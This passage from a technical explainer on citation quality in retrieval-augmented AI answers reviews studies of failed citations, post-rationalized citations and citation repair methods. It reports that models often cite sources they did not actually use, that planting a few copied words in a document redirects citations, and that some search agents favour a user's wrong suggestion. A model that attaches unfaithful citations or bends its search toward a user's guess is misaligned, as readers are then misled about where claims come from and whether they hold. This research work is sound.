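| Type of failure | True claims (of 900) | False claims (of 100) | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page has expired or blocks the verifier | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| The source doesn't mention the claim | 117 | 30 | 80% |
| The source contradicts the claim | 18 | 25 | 42% |

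In this example, pages expire equally often for true and false claims, so an expired page leaves the probability that the claim is true at 90%. A dead link was also no reason to doubt the claim in a case Seo and colleagues describe, where a model cited a major US climate assessment on a government site that had shut down months earlier.

A contradiction is much more serious. In another case from the New York Times article, an overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the organization's website, which lists him as a member. Other contradictions are less clear because the cited page may be out of date, but a builder should still check contradicted claims first.

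The result also depends on the subject. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims but only 48.2% of climate claims, which came mostly from searches for the weather. Google took the temperatures from a live feed, and the numbers had changed by the time the researchers collected the cited pages. Claims about school closures had the same problem. If 90% of weather claims were true, and citations failed for 50% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, a claim with a failed citation would still have an 88% chance of being true.

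When the subject is obscure, a claim whose citation fails can be more likely false than true. If only 60% of the claims were true, and citations still failed for 20% of true claims and 60% of false ones, a claim with a failed citation would have a 33% chance of being true.

For the same reason, a failed citation is a stronger warning that a claim is false when the system usually cites well. Suppose 90% of claims are true in each of two systems, and citations fail for 60% of the false claims in both. Then 6% of all claims are false and have a failed citation. If citations fail for 12% of all claims in the first system, half of the claims with failed citations are true. If they fail for 45% in the second, which is about the rate of the worst model that Seo and colleagues tested, 87% of the claims with failed citations are true.

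None of the three studies separately measured how often citations fail for true claims and for false claims. A builder can estimate these rates by checking a random sample of claims, including some whose citations passed, against independent sources. The sample should be large enough to give separate results for the main subjects and types of failure.

### What the reader has lost

These numbers support the view that a failed citation is only weak evidence that a claim is false. In the first example, a builder who deleted every claim with a failed citation would lose 180 true claims and remove 60 false ones. The consulting firm Deloitte made a related argument when it stood by a report's findings after removing false references.

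But a failed citation raises the chance of an error from one in ten to one in four, and a reader who sees the claim without its citation can't know that the citation failed. In *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google tells readers to check important information in more than one place and to click the supporting links, but a stripped claim has no link to click. Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, raised this problem even for true answers, asking "how can you know it is true? How can you check?" Buchmann and Gurevych point out that the reader must either search for more sources or discard an answer that may be good.

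Both views can be right about the same claim, because the builder may have good reason to think it is probably true while the reader has only the sentence to go on. How much this matters depends on what the reader will do with the claim. A 75% chance of being right may be tolerable for the cost of repairing a bridge, but it would be dangerous for the dose of a drug.

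## Whether the model used the source it cited

A source can support a claim that the model took from somewhere else. Suppose the model that wrote the bridge answer had already learned the opening year, 1932, in training. It could write sentence 1 from memory and attach [1] because source 1 gives the same year. That citation would pass every check described so far, even though the model would have written the same sentence without source 1.

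Citation faithfulness means that the model relied on the source it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for it: the search retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Filters routinely test the first two. The third is much harder to test, because a model that wrote the claim first and then attached a citation (post-rationalization) can produce the same text as one that used the source.

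For a reader who only wants to know when the bridge opened, it is enough that the cited source supports the answer. Source 1 is good evidence for 1932 whether or not the model read it, so Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) go too far in *Cited but Unused* when they argue that a passage can't confirm a claim it didn't produce. Whether the model used a source matters more when someone removes that source. A court that withdraws a document from its chatbot's collection will want to know which old answers drew on it, and citation markers are a poor guide to that.

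### Four combinations of citation and use

| | What stripping removes | What stays in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and used | A true record of where the claim came from | The claim, still based on the source |
| Cited but not used | A misleading record | The claim, still based on memory or another source |
| Used but not cited | No marker, though the source may vanish from the list | The source's influence on the prose |
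| Neither cited nor used | At most an entry in the list | The same claims, with the same origins |

Sentence 4 of the bridge answer probably belongs in the second row. Unless the model misread source 3, it got the figure of 12 million elsewhere. In that case, deleting [3] removes a false record of where the figure came from, but the figure stays in the answer and its origin is still unknown.

Sentence 5 is closer to the case in the first row. The model probably took the shops' losses from source 4, so deleting [4] removes an accurate record of where half the comparison came from. Deleting source 4 from the reference list too would hide the source completely, even though the sentence would still depend on it.

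A real answer may not fit a single case in the table, because a model can combine a fact partly recalled from training with information from two or three passages. The table also doesn't show how common each case is, and measuring that takes an experiment.

### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. It first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, then writes the answer without citations, and finally writes it again with them. The questions were real ones that people had typed into a search engine, and each came with five passages from Wikipedia. The test had four steps:

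1. The model answers a question and cites its sources.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different document.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered document among its sources.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for that phrase.

The planted phrase contains no information about the question, so a model that cites what it used should ignore it. When the researchers planted the phrase in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The figure was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for documents that it had already cited for something else.

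The paper's abstract presents the 57% as the share of citations that lack faithfulness. The figure measures how often the model cited a document because of planted words, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. Most systems' documents contain no planted phrases. However, a model that isn't influenced by planted words may still have written the claim from memory.

### A repeat with four planted words

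Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They required exactly one citation per sentence. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most characters and added them to a retrieved passage that the sentence hadn't cited.

In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still among its sources.

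They also added a control that the original test lacked. A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so they subtract the rate at which that happens:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, the second term is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Khan and Bhuyan chose the passage because that answer didn't cite it for that sentence.

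| Questions from | Claims tested | Citations that moved | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 371 | 52 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 319 | 29 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 433 | 64 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 864 | 25 | 2.9% |

Another version shows that raw rates can look alarming without a control. Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, then counted any citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer. Planting the words lowered the citation rate from 100% to between 79% and 90%. The rate without them was 100% because Khan and Bhuyan had picked passages that the answer cited.

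Khan and Bhuyan mainly wanted to find out whether training for correct answers also makes citations more faithful. They compared the model with three search agents that other researchers had built from it using reinforcement learning, which in this case rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers. None of the agents did measurably better. Their rates ranged from 1.6 percentage points below the original model's to 4.3 points above, and the only statistically significant difference was a rise from 2.9% to 5.9% for one agent on RAGTruth.

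This is expected because the reward doesn't depend on which passage the model cites. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points but could have missed a smaller one. It also gave every model the same five passages, although the agents had learned to run their own searches.

Khan and Bhuyan mention another possible explanation for their results, which is that a model citing a passage with the planted words may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They haven't checked by hand how often this happens. The explanation is somewhat plausible in the Ledger case, because the planted words follow a summary about the Joker.

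### Why 57% and 14% aren't comparable

The two studies differ in how they chose the text to plant, as well as in model size. Command R+ marks the exact words that each citation covers, so Wallat and colleagues could plant a complete phrase. Qwen2.5 doesn't, and the rule of taking the four longest words can split a phrase.

The two studies also counted different cases. Wallat and colleagues included only those in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time, while Khan and Bhuyan included every case. For random documents, Wallat and colleagues counted 116 citations in 936 cases, or 12%. Over all 1,344 cases, the rate would be 8.6%, not far from the 10.8% that Khan and Bhuyan found with unrelated passages on Natural Questions.

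The same adjustment would bring 57% down to between 36% and 40%, still well above 14.0%. Part of the remaining gap may come from the citation format. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so a planted document only has to be cited alongside the original, whereas in the later study it had to replace the original. Neither study tested this explanation. A builder who wants a figure for a particular system will have to run the test on it.

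### Changing the citation without changing the answer

The planting tests don't show how a model comes to cite a passage it didn't need. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the internal computations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied intermediate values from one run into the other, one location at a time, and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation marker at the end of its answer.

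Many parts of the network contributed to the model's decision to either open a bracket or end the sentence. In an early step, the model matched "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question, and it carried a signal of that match forward to the point of decision. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences.

When Van Dort and Heuss turned these parts down, they suppressed 9 of 13 citations that the model had wrongly added to irrelevant documents, with only a minor loss of correct answers. Turning the parts up restored more than 90% of missing citations and had a negligible effect on the answers. They conclude that citing can run partly in parallel with answering.

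This fits the planting results well, since four copied words are enough to create a match. But the two processes aren't completely separate. On harder questions that needed several documents, turning up the same parts of the model also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. Van Dort and Heuss studied one model and didn't trace how it produces the answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap.

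### Removing a source and measuring the change

A more direct test of use is to take a source away and see what happens. *AttriBoT* (2024) gives the standard formula, which scores the existing answer with and without the source:

influence of source i = log P(answer | question, all sources) − log P(answer | question, all sources except i)

P is the probability that the model assigns to the exact text of the answer. Suppose the model gives sentence 2 of the bridge answer a probability of 0.60 with all five sources and 0.06 without source 2. The influence of source 2 is log(0.60/0.06), or about 2.3. If removing source 5 leaves the probability at 0.60, the influence of source 5 is zero.

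The test runs the model once with all the sources and once more with each source removed, so the bridge answer, which has five sources, takes six runs. An answer with a hundred sources takes 101, which can require far more computation than writing the answer did. Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities, so a builder using one of them has to delete the source, generate a new answer and compare the two texts.

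### Why an unchanged answer proves little

Other sources may contain the same fact. If sources 2 and 5 both said that the bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day, deleting either one would leave the answer unchanged, even if the model had copied the figure from the deleted source.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this with long reports that repeat their figures in charts, text and summaries. They asked four models questions about facts that appeared more than once, then covered the place that the benchmark lists as the evidence. The models still gave 76% to 94% of their correct answers, but only 20% to 53% when the researchers covered every copy they had found. A test that covered only the listed place would have wrongly suggested that 41% to 56% of the correct answers didn't depend on the fact.

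These percentages come from 25 to 32 questions per model, which Yuan and colleagues chose because the facts had copies. But copies are common in retrieved material, because a search looks for passages on the same subject. In a separate set of 196 questions, each with 15 retrieved passages or images, 52% had at least one necessary fact supported by two or more sources. A builder should therefore remove all the copies together. This can show that the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used.

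The model may also have learned the fact in training. If so, it can still write 1932 after source 1 is removed, whether or not it used source 1 the first time. A source can also change the probability of a word without changing which word the model writes. If removing the source lowers the probability of the next word from 0.9 to 0.6, that word is still the most likely one, and the model will normally write it again.

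### ProvenAI's labels

A changed answer is better evidence of influence, but only if the builder has a sensible standard for how much change counts. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, describe a system that removes each retrieved document in turn, generates a new answer and scores the difference:

score = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in its citations

Both changes run from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The system then compares the score with a threshold and gives each document one of four labels:

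| | Score at or above the threshold | Score below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

Faizan and Alharthi give the example of a model asked whether the filmmakers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two right documents out of ten. After the removal test, the system labelled one cited document "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation". It labelled seven of the uncited documents "influential" and the eighth "low influence". Faizan and Alharthi present this as a gap between what the model cites and what shapes its answer.

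The labels aren't strong enough evidence for that. The threshold is usually the median score of the documents for that question, so about half of them are labeled influential, however large or small the scores are. Here eight were, presumably because several had the same score. The average score in this example was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so every document must have scored at least about 0.65, including the one whose citation the system labeled hallucinated. Removing almost any document seems to have changed nearly all of the wording, probably because the model rewrote its explanation each time.

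The example is also the only removal result the researchers report in detail. Testing all 7,405 questions would have taken 11 runs per question, or more than 81,000 in total, and they switched the test off for the full evaluation.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses a relative threshold, which causes a similar problem. It credits every source whose influence is at least the average among sources with positive influence. With five such sources, the threshold is 20% of their total influence. At least one of them always meets it, so the rule credits a source whenever any influence is positive, even if that influence is tiny and the model wrote the claim from memory. A fixed minimum, set by measuring the effect of removing passages clearly irrelevant to the question, would avoid this.

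### Changing a fact instead of deleting it

Abbas and colleagues avoid some of these problems by editing the sources. They find a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one in every passage, and ask the question again. For the bridge answer, they would change 1932 to, say, 1957. The model relied on the passages if its new answer gives 1957, and on memory if it still gives 1932. They discard answers that give both years or neither.

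Across six open models with up to 15 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The four larger models cited a source for 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as for claims taken from the retrieved passages. These rates shouldn't be compared with the planting results, because a claim can come from the retrieved passages and still be cited to the wrong one.

The measured memory rate depends on how the passages are edited. In an early version of their test, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and have its answer counted as memory. Fixing this roughly halved the rates. For one model, the memory rate was 4.6% when dates were moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they were moved by 120 to 200 years, presumably because a wildly wrong date is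 easier to reject.

Abbas and colleagues used these results as the reference to check how well the removal test identifies claims that came from memory. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory above a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Removing a passage measures how much it adds to a claim's probability, which doesn't necessarily show where the claim came from.

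A standard support check did no better than guessing at separating claims the model made from memory from claims it drew from the cited passages. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model choosing citations that agree with what it remembers, but the passages in their experiment had been edited so that they no longer agreed. For one model, the cited passage contained the claim's number for none of the 35 claims from memory, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. A text search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the result mainly shows that the verifier handled numbers badly. Their explanation does hold for unedited sources, because a support check can't distinguish memory from source when the two agree.

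An easier test is to ask the question without any sources. If the model gives the same figure, it could have written the claim from memory, but this doesn't show that it did. One model produced 220 of the tested figures without any passages, yet it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

Another easy option is to ask the model afterwards whether it used the document or its own knowledge. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters produce these self-reports. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every word in a cache and uses them to process later words. The researchers edited this cache after the model answered but before asking it about the source.

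In one test, the document said that the capital of France is Tokyo, and the model, following its instructions, answered "Tokyo". After the researchers deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with one about Canada, the model still reported that its answer came from the document. On this set of simple facts, these edits never changed what any of the four models reported.

The next experiment used two runs with the same question and the same answer, "Paris", but different documents. One document stated the capital and the other was irrelevant. When the researchers copied the cached results for the question and answer from one run into the other, the model's report always matched the run those results came from, whichever document was present. The report therefore depends on something stored in the cache while the model was answering.

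Afendulev and colleagues don't claim that the reports are accurate, although the result sounds promising for audits. When a document contains an answer the model could also give without it, such as "Paris", the model reports the document as its source. The experiments can't show whether the model used the document or the document was merely present. The researchers also kept only runs in which the model's first report was the expected one.

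If a system deletes a source and then resends the conversation as new text, the model processes everything again without the document. The cached results from the original answer are gone, and the study doesn't show what the model would report in that case.

### Pages that the answer never cites

All the tests so far need access to the system, but an outsider studying a commercial search product usually has only the answer and perhaps a log of the pages found. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* compares about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025 with their logs. It estimates that on a typical question about current affairs, with five pages in the log, Google's Gemini models would leave 3.04 relevant pages uncited and Perplexity's Sonar would leave 3.12.

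The audit counts every page in the log as "relevant" and assumes that the company had already filtered out pages that didn't matter. It doesn't test whether any page affected the answer, so some of the three pages may belong in the "used but not cited" row of the table above, and others may have had no effect.

The figure for OpenAI's GPT-4o models was just 0.18, but that probably reflects shorter logs. About 7% of the pages those models cited weren't in their logs, which suggests that OpenAI had trimmed the logs or that the models cited addresses from memory.

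Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers, so a filter would have had almost nothing to strip. Anyone looking for answers that a withdrawn page may have influenced should search the saved text of everything the model received, because searching the citations would miss most of them.

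## Finding another source for the claim

Repair means changing a claim or its citation while leaving the rest of the answer in place. The mildest repair keeps the claim and gives it a different source. A program can match the claim to another source the system has already retrieved, or search for a new one.

When a cited source doesn't support a claim, another retrieved document often does. Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *CiteFix*, audited answers from four language models in a product they were developing. Of the facts that the cited sources didn't support, between 67% and 91%, depending on the model, appeared in another retrieved document. This is the best argument for looking further, because a true claim gets back a source that the reader can check, which neither deleting the sentence nor adding a warning would achieve.

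### How CiteFix matches claims to sources

CiteFix corrects citations in three steps:

1. It splits the answer at the citation markers and treats the text before each marker, or group of markers, as one factual point.
2. It scores every retrieved document for similarity to that point.
3. It replaces the point's citations with the same number of top-scoring documents.

CiteFix never changes the number of citations, so a point that had one citation still has one afterward, even if no document supports it. If a filter deletes a sentence's citation marker before CiteFix runs, CiteFix has nothing to replace, and step 1 merges that sentence with the next one that has a marker.

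Maheshwari and colleagues tested five scoring methods on the cheapest of three unnamed models. The gains below are relative to the same model without correction.

| Scoring method | What it measures | Accurate answers | Facts correctly cited | Seconds per point (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Words that the point and the document have in common | +12.7% | +12.0% | 0.014 |
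| Shared words and search score | 80% shared words, 20% the document's match to the user's question | +15.5% | +13.6% | 0.015 |
| BERTScore | How close each word in the point is in meaning to its best match in the document | +2.6% | +3.2% | 0.389 |
| Fine-tuned BERTScore | The same, after training on supporting and non-supporting documents | +15.8% | +13.7% | 0.389 |
| Language model | A second model's choice of the best document | +1.9% | +7.0% | 1.586 |

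A sixth idea, using the model's internal attention scores to see which document it drew on, got only a toy demonstration.

The second method did almost as well as the trained one and ran about 26 times as fast. It also let the cheap model beat an uncorrected model that costs 12 times as much. But the test had only 50 questions, so the best gain was at most six more accurate answers. One of the other models already cited well, and it gave up to four fewer accurate answers with the second method. A builder should therefore test the methods on the model that writes the answers.

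Word matching has the same weakness as the models in the planting tests, which cited a document because of a few copied words. "The repairs cost 12 million euros" differs from "The repairs cost 9 million euros" only in the number, so CiteFix would probably choose source 3 again.

### Checking the new match

In *AtomCite*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt CiteFix and ran it on 928 page citations, about two-thirds of which they had made wrong on purpose. Their version raised the share of correct citations from 34% to 50%. Moving citations could have raised it to 73% at most, because only 362 of the 610 errors were supported claims attached to the wrong page. In the rest, the claim was at least partly unsupported.

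AtomCite, their own system, can also remove claims. It reached 87% to 90% and kept about 92% of the correct claims. It looks for a better page only within two pages of the cited one. For 31% of the correct claims with a wrong page, the right page was farther away, and its rule is to remove such claims. Qian, Wang and colleagues also warn that moving a citation can give an invented claim a plausible page, which they consider more dangerous than no citation.

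A safer design separates proposing a source from approving it. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses BM25, a standard word-matching formula, to propose another retrieved passage. A verifier then checks the passage. The system moves the citation to that passage if it passes and otherwise flags the claim for a person to review.

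On 1,375 questions about research papers, BM25 ranked the right passage first 69% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. The second check is still essential, because a passage that refutes a claim uses much the same words as one that supports it.

Goo and colleagues found that most claims with a genuinely bad citation in real answers had no better source among the retrieved passages. The CiteFix audit found the opposite, so the value of matching claims to other retrieved passages depends on the system.

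### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

Restoring a citation means finding a source for a finished sentence. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with having the model cite as it writes, using four datasets: general questions (ALCE), questions about long documents (LongBench-Cite), sentences from scientific papers (REASONS) and short claims to verify (FEVER). They measured coverage, the share of expected citations that appear in the response, and correctness, which combines precision and recall, so both wrong and missing citations lower it.

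Each cell gives the result for citing while writing, then for citing afterwards.

| Dataset | Coverage, basic retrieval | Correctness, basic retrieval | Coverage, advanced methods | Correctness, advanced methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 34% → 62% | 32% → 34% | 37% → 75% | 21% → 42% |
| LongBench-Cite | 58% → 78% | 17% → 9% | 65% → 78% | 12% → 12% |
| REASONS | 80% → 81% | 28% → 27% | 97% → 99% | 27% → 26% |
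| FEVER | 70% → 75% | 77% → 67% | 27% → 74% | 94% → 77% |

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing as the first choice for high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most, such as strict claim verification. Human raters also preferred citing afterwards. They judged 78% of those answers correct, compared with 69% of answers cited during writing. They found invented or out-of-set citations in 37% of the answers cited afterwards, compared with 41% of those cited during writing.

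The case for citing afterwards is weaker than the recommendation suggests. The advanced columns compare two different methods, so the timing of the citations may not explain the gap. With basic retrieval, the closer comparison, citing afterwards raised coverage on all four datasets but lowered correctness on three. Coverage is also hard to interpret, because the paper defines it in almost the same words as recall but reports very different values for the two. A builder who adds citations afterwards can expect to find more of the right sources but also many wrong ones.

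### Changing the markers but not the words

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, combined the two approaches in a method they call generate-then-refine. One model writes the answer with citations. A second model, the refiner, then returns only the numbers of the sources each statement should cite. Software can use those numbers to add and remove citation markers, so the refiner cannot alter the text.

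To train the refiner, the researchers removed the citations from example statements and used another model to check whether each possible combination of sources supported each statement. The refiner can therefore learn that some statements need two sources together.

Most of the improvement was in precision. On one set of questions, the precision of the model GLM-4-9B rose from 42% to 72% and its recall from 62% to 66%. On another set, Llama-3-8B's precision rose from 73% to 82% but its recall fell from 73% to 69%, so on balance the refiner removed some citations that the sentences needed.

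Generate-then-refine can't correct a false sentence, supply a missing qualification or find a source that the search missed. For sentence 4 of the bridge answer, the best it can do is return an empty list, which produces a stripped claim.

The researchers' own version of recall would hide that result because it excludes any uncited statement that the retrieved sources don't support, so that introductory remarks don't lower the score. Without their citation markers, sentences 3, 4 and 5 would all be excluded, and the bridge answer's recall would rise from 40% to 100%.

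### Putting a known citation back

A model may fail to restore a citation even when the right source is known. *ReadingMachine* (Morrissey, 2026) describes a program that writes long overviews of large document collections. The program rewrites each section repeatedly to add points that earlier drafts left out. About a third of the citations disappeared during these rewrites.

Morrissey gave the model a list of the missing citations and the points they supported, and asked it to add the citations back to the text. The model added only about a third of them. Morrissey suspects that models learn to write readable paragraphs, which rarely contain so many citations, and that this habit outweighs the instruction.

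The solution was to have the model write patches instead of a full rewrite. Each patch quoted a sentence and gave either a replacement for it or a new sentence to add after it. Ordinary code then made the change. This worked better, although the code couldn't apply a patch when the model misquoted the sentence. The final overview had 137 citations for 152 documents.

These figures come from one project, so one-third is only a rough guide. A builder who wants to keep the prose unchanged can accept patches that add a marker and reject those that add a sentence.

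### Running a new search

If no retrieved source supports the claim, the system can search again. *ReCite* (2026) describes a system for academic writing that checks each candidate paper against the claim and repeats the search if the check fails, because a paper can be on the right subject without supporting the claim. The model in *ATTRICITE* (2026) only searches a scholarly index for the paper that a human author originally cited, so a separate step has to check whether the paper it finds supports the claim.

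A new search can also find pages that repeat the same mistake. The fact-checking method in *CoVer* (2026) rejects a source that merely quotes a claim or rumor, or that concerns a different person, date or scope. The model did not have the new source when it wrote the sentence, so the removal log should record that the citation was added later.

### A search for support tends to find support

The main objection to this repair is that a program looking for a page that gives the figure as 12 million may find one and pass over several that give 9 million. The same can happen when people search, as they did when Deloitte replaced false references in its report.

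In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) show that searching for support or for refutation can affect which documents are found. They used a fact-checking system in which a model writes an imaginary article about a claim and the program looks for real documents that resemble it. They asked for one article supporting the claim and another refuting it. Only about 42% of the documents retrieved by either search were retrieved by both.

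The system's final verdicts changed little, which is somewhat reassuring. But that system weighs the evidence before reaching a verdict, whereas a repair program may stop at the first page that supports the claim.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested what happens when a user suggests a wrong answer and asks the model to check it. The models searched small collections of invented documents that contained evidence on both sides. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the suggestion lowered the share of trials in which the search returned any contrary evidence by 55.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 43.5 points. Part of this effect may come from the search tool, which matched words, so a query containing the wrong name favored documents that mentioned that name.

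Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect. Three other models found contrary evidence about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. When instructed to look for evidence against the leading answer, GLM-5 became 30.1 points more accurate, while MiniMax M2.5 opened more contrary evidence but became 10.5 points less accurate.

### Searching for the question as well as the claim

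One response is to search for both the claim and its opposite. Biswas and Uzuner tested this in *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026), using five models and four sets of claims. Accuracy rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with evidence from Google, but never by more than 5.7 points. Results with Wikipedia were mixed.

Negation works poorly for claims that contain figures. Biswas and Uzuner's program turned a claim that 5% of perinatal deaths are due to low birth weight into a claim that 95% are not, which does not contradict the original. A search for "the repairs did not cost 12 million euros" could miss a page giving the true cost, because that page need not mention 12 million. A neutral question, such as "how much did the repairs cost?", can find the page whatever figure it gives.

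A fairer test of the claim would therefore go as follows:

1. Turn the claim into a question that leaves out the doubtful detail, such as "How much did the 2021 bridge repairs cost?"
2. Search for both the question and the claim.
3. Record every source that supports or contradicts the claim, including those retrieved for the original answer.
4. Add a citation only if a source supports the whole claim and no equally good source contradicts it.
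5. Stop at a limit set in advance, and then edit or remove the claim.

None of these studies tested the full procedure, but each step addresses a known weakness. The limit matters because each extra candidate gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts 5% of bad sources and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 bad candidates is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *CiteAnchor* (2026) describes a system for correcting false references that allows one extra web search and proposes a correction only if exactly one candidate remains.

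The verifier should also be stricter here than in the original filter. Goo and colleagues chose a lenient one because it took little compute and told good citations from bad about as well as the alternatives. In one test it accepted 46% of the passages that didn't support the claim, which would be far too many when approving new sources.

In the bridge example, a search for the closure date finds a council notice confirming that the bridge closed in 2021. Nothing contradicts the notice, so it becomes source 6, and a real citation to it replaces [7] in sentence 3.

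Suppose the figure in sentence 4 is wrong. The search for the question finds the city's accounts, which give 9 million, as source 3 does. The search for the claim finds a blog that gives 12 million without citing a source. A program that looked only for a supporting page would cite the blog. Under the test above, sentence 4 gets no citation and is then edited or removed.

Sentence 5 gets no citation either, because it is false if the repairs cost 9 million.

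## Deleting, replacing or rewriting the claim

Sentence 4 of the bridge answer still has no citation, and the remaining repairs change its text. A program can delete the claim, replace it with words from the source, or have a model rewrite it to match the source. Deleting the claim also removes anything true in it. Rewriting keeps more of what was true, but the model may make another mistake.

### The Leiden repair experiment

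*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), from Leiden University, compares the three repairs using RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers in which people have marked the passages that the source doesn't support. The answers respond to questions, summarize documents or turn structured data into prose.

A detector picked out 916 of 2,700 answers as likely to contain unsupported content, and a simple program split these into 7,926 claims. The verifier, a language model called Qwen-2.5-32B, then said whether the source supported each claim. The researchers turned the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" into a score:

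support = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 went to repair. The researchers made three versions of each answer:

- **Deletion** removes the claim.
- **Replacement** puts the source fragment that best matches the claim in its place. If that fragment fails the checks below, the program deletes the claim.
- **Rewriting** has a smaller model rewrite the claim. If the new text fails the checks, the program tries replacement and then deletion.

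The checks look for numbers, dates and names in the new text that don't appear in the source, and the verifier also scores the new text. Three language models then judged each complete answer before and after repair.

| | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept, including changed ones | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text kept | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
| Fall in answers judged to contain unsupported content: Qwen (main judge) | 39.2 points | 31.7 points | 28.4 points |
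| The same: Llama | 26.1 points | 22.3 points | 20.9 points |
| The same: Gemma | 4.3 points | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |

According to all three judges, deletion removed the most unsupported content and kept the least text, while rewriting removed the least and kept the most. Even the rewriting version deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 claims sent to repair, more than half. It replaced 913 with a rewrite and 459 with a source fragment.

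One claim said that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source gave the possible prison term but not the date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while replacing or rewriting it removed the date and kept the prison term.

Replacement failed badly on a restaurant description. The original claim called the ambiance classy and casual, with some upscale and trendy touches. The program replaced it with a source sentence that called the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence is well supported because it comes from the source, but it no longer describes the ambiance. The claim still counts as kept in the study's retention figures. A builder who uses replacement should therefore also check that the new text is about the same thing as the old.

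### Repairs to claims that were fine

The verifier flagged many claims for repair that the human annotators had not marked. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to the annotations. The verifier flagged 2,584 of these, but the annotators had marked only 1,035 of the flagged claims as containing unsupported text. Its precision was 0.401, so about three in five flagged claims had no marked error. Its recall was 0.858, because it flagged 1,035 of the 1,206 claims that did have one.

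Changing the threshold doesn't help much. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise precision only to 0.464 and reduce recall to 0.789. The same threshold also sent to repair about half of the claims in answers to questions, compared with about a third of the claims in summaries.

As a result, the program edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that the annotators had found clean. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each one it edited. Some of these edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed, but the study doesn't show how many. Still, a verifier good enough to pick claims for a person to review may not be good enough to delete them by itself, and a builder should measure its precision before letting it delete claims.

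The judges also have problems. Before any repair, the main judge found unsupported content in 74.4% of the clean answers. Gemma found it in more than 94% of answers in every version, so its rates could barely improve after a repair. The order of the three repairs is therefore more reliable than the size of the differences. Nobody measured whether the edited answers were complete, readable or useful, so the experiment doesn't show which repair is best for readers.

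### Why deletion improves the score

The judges counted answers with at least one unsupported claim. A shorter answer has fewer chances to contain one, so deleting claims improves the score even if the program chooses them at random.

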